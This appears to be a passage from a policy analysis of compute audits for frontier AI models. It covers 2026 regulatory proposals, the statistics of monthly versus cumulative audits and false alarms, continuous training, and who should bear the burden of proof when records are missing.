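Several proposals from 2026 would give outsiders a larger role. One of them, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommended in June that developers have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their safety evaluations and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Compute audits would need a similar rule, because a lenient auditor could accept larger errors in each record.

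In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would go further (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would check that safety practices worked as described. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing against relying on self-regulation because a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

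These checks mainly concern safety practices and capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the outside checks but has more confidence than Amodei in caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Compute records would still matter for one of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop later ones. In the earlier proposal for compute disclosures, Lifland argues that auditors could not verify such a delay without accounting for all of a company's compute, because the restricted model might be running on chips that nobody monitors.

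Embedded evaluators could also help compute auditors by sampling records every week, before the developer deletes the data, and by witnessing the reference recordings for sensors. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

The order in which a government introduces these measures matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises an OpenAI framework for presenting its obligations as a list when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Compute audits also have prerequisites, since a power to demand detailed logs achieves little if no earlier rule required the developer to keep them.

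### Twelve audits a year

Frequent audits find violations sooner, but they cost more and produce more false alarms. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking several times as often costs roughly several times as much. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of failing each audit, and the audits are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly audits is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

If a developer breaks the rule in only one month, only that month's check can detect it. If the check has a 5% risk limit, the developer has up to a 5% chance of escaping detection, and the other 11 monthly checks do not reduce that chance.

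If a dishonest developer could demand 12 audits of one false declaration, it would have the same 46% chance of passing at least once. Auditors therefore have to treat repeated audits of one declaration as a single test with one risk limit.

Regulators could reduce false alarms by acting only after several failures, much as Kimpson's current monitor requires three suspicious readings out of five. This works for training that lasts longer than a few readings, but it works less well for monthly audits, because a serious violation can take place within a single month. If regulators acted only when a developer failed at least two of 12 audits, the annual chance of a false alarm would fall from 46% to 12%, but the chance of catching a violation confined to one month would fall from 95% to about 41%.

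A better response to one failure is a focused investigation. With a 5% false-alarm rate, ten honest developers would together face about six unnecessary investigations a year, which a regulator could probably manage.

### A run spread over several periods

Every monthly audit can be correct even though the total exceeds the threshold. Suppose a regulator applies a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by checking that no model uses more than 10^25 in a month. A developer declares 8×10^24 for one model every month but uses 9.9×10^24. All 12 audits should pass the developer, because it never exceeded the monthly limit. After a year, it has declared 9.6×10^25 FLOP but used 1.19×10^26, which is over the threshold.

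Together, the 12 audits do support a conclusion about the total, with the same 5% risk. If the true total exceeded 1.2×10^26, the sum of the monthly limits, then at least one month exceeded its limit, and that month's audit had at most a 5% chance of passing. Monthly audits therefore protect a cumulative threshold only if the monthly limits add up to no more than that threshold.

Separate monthly tests would take three times as many draws as a cumulative test in the 40,000-chip example. The regulator could divide the 90 days into three months and give each a third of the decision margin. Hidden work would still have to fill 6.5% of a month's capacity to exceed that month's share, so each month would need 45 clean draws, or 135 in total. With a cumulative test, the auditors could draw 15 records a month and accept the total only if all 45 were clean. Hidden work that exceeds the total margin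 has the best chance of passing if the developer spreads it evenly over the months, and even then the chance is below 5%.

This plan also lets auditors check each month's records before the developer deletes them, but they have to wait until the end for a decision. With only the first 15 draws, auditors would miss a 6.5% understatement about 36% of the time.

Erben and colleagues expect that developers could move to continuous training, in which a model's compute accumulates without a clear start or finish. They suggest that a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to training that it projects will pass the threshold within a set period. When one company extends another's model, the compute from both counts. An auditor would need to keep running totals for each model of both the declared compute and the verified upper limit. If a developer declares 3×10^25 FLOP in each of three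 years, the declared total is 9×10^25. If each year's audit allowed actual compute to be up to 12% above the declared figure, the upper limit is 1.008×10^26, just above the threshold.

A total ban on training would avoid this problem, since training in any month would be a violation. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers it arguably harder to verify that training stays below a FLOP limit than to verify that chips run only permitted models. A FLOP limit would let some training continue, though.

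Adding up discrepancies over several months can also reveal an understatement too small to detect reliably in any one month. Suppose a developer understates its compute every month by half the standard error of the auditors' measurement. If the auditors test each month separately and keep the annual false-alarm rate to 5%, they have an 18% chance of detecting the understatement within the year. If they instead test the sum once at the end of the year, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance rises to 53%, because independent measurement errors partly cancel. A measurement error that repeats every month would also add up, and could look like cheating.

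A sequential version would test the running sum every month, with alarm levels high enough to keep false alarms to 5% over the whole year. It would detect slightly fewer small understatements by the end of the year, but could find a large one within a month.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

With a presumption against the developer when evidence is missing, the developer gains nothing by deleting the records of hidden training. The developer is also the party best able to keep those records.

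Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. Regulators could also make refusal itself an offence, so that they would not have to decide what the developer had done with its chips.

The objection is that honest companies can have poor records. A developer with faulty records for 5% of its chip-hours would have a 90% chance of failing a test that requires 45 clean draws. The burden would probably be heaviest for companies that rent chips from several clouds and have few staff to reconcile the logs. The burden could also be out of proportion to the mistake. If the 40,000-chip cluster lost all its records for 30 days, the worst-case total for those days would be 1.03×10^26 FLOP. That alone would put a model above the threshold, and the lost month would stay in its cumulative record.

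A failed audit is also weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 5 of 100 declarations are false and the other 95 come from honest developers with faulty records for 1% of their chip-hours. About 5 false declarations and 35 true ones would fail the same test, so only about one failure in eight would come from a false declaration.

It therefore makes sense to require different standards of proof for different consequences. A failed audit could be enough to apply the duties for models above the threshold, such as extra safety testing, while a fine for a false declaration would require evidence that it was false. EU law already contains some of the rules this would need. Erben and colleagues suggest that the Commission could use its power to designate a model as posing systemic risk if it suspected the provider had not complied. The provider could then argue that the model poses no such risk, even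 if it could no longer prove how much compute it had used.

Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that it is not arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A compute audit leaves less to judgement, because a regulator can publish the sample size, the tolerated error and the treatment of missing records before training starts. The hardest cases would involve developers with plausible excuses for lost records. If auditors accepted such excuses case by case, they would no longer know the chance of accepting a false total. They could be more lenient and still keep the risk limit if, before sampling began, they chose a test that allows a few bad draws.
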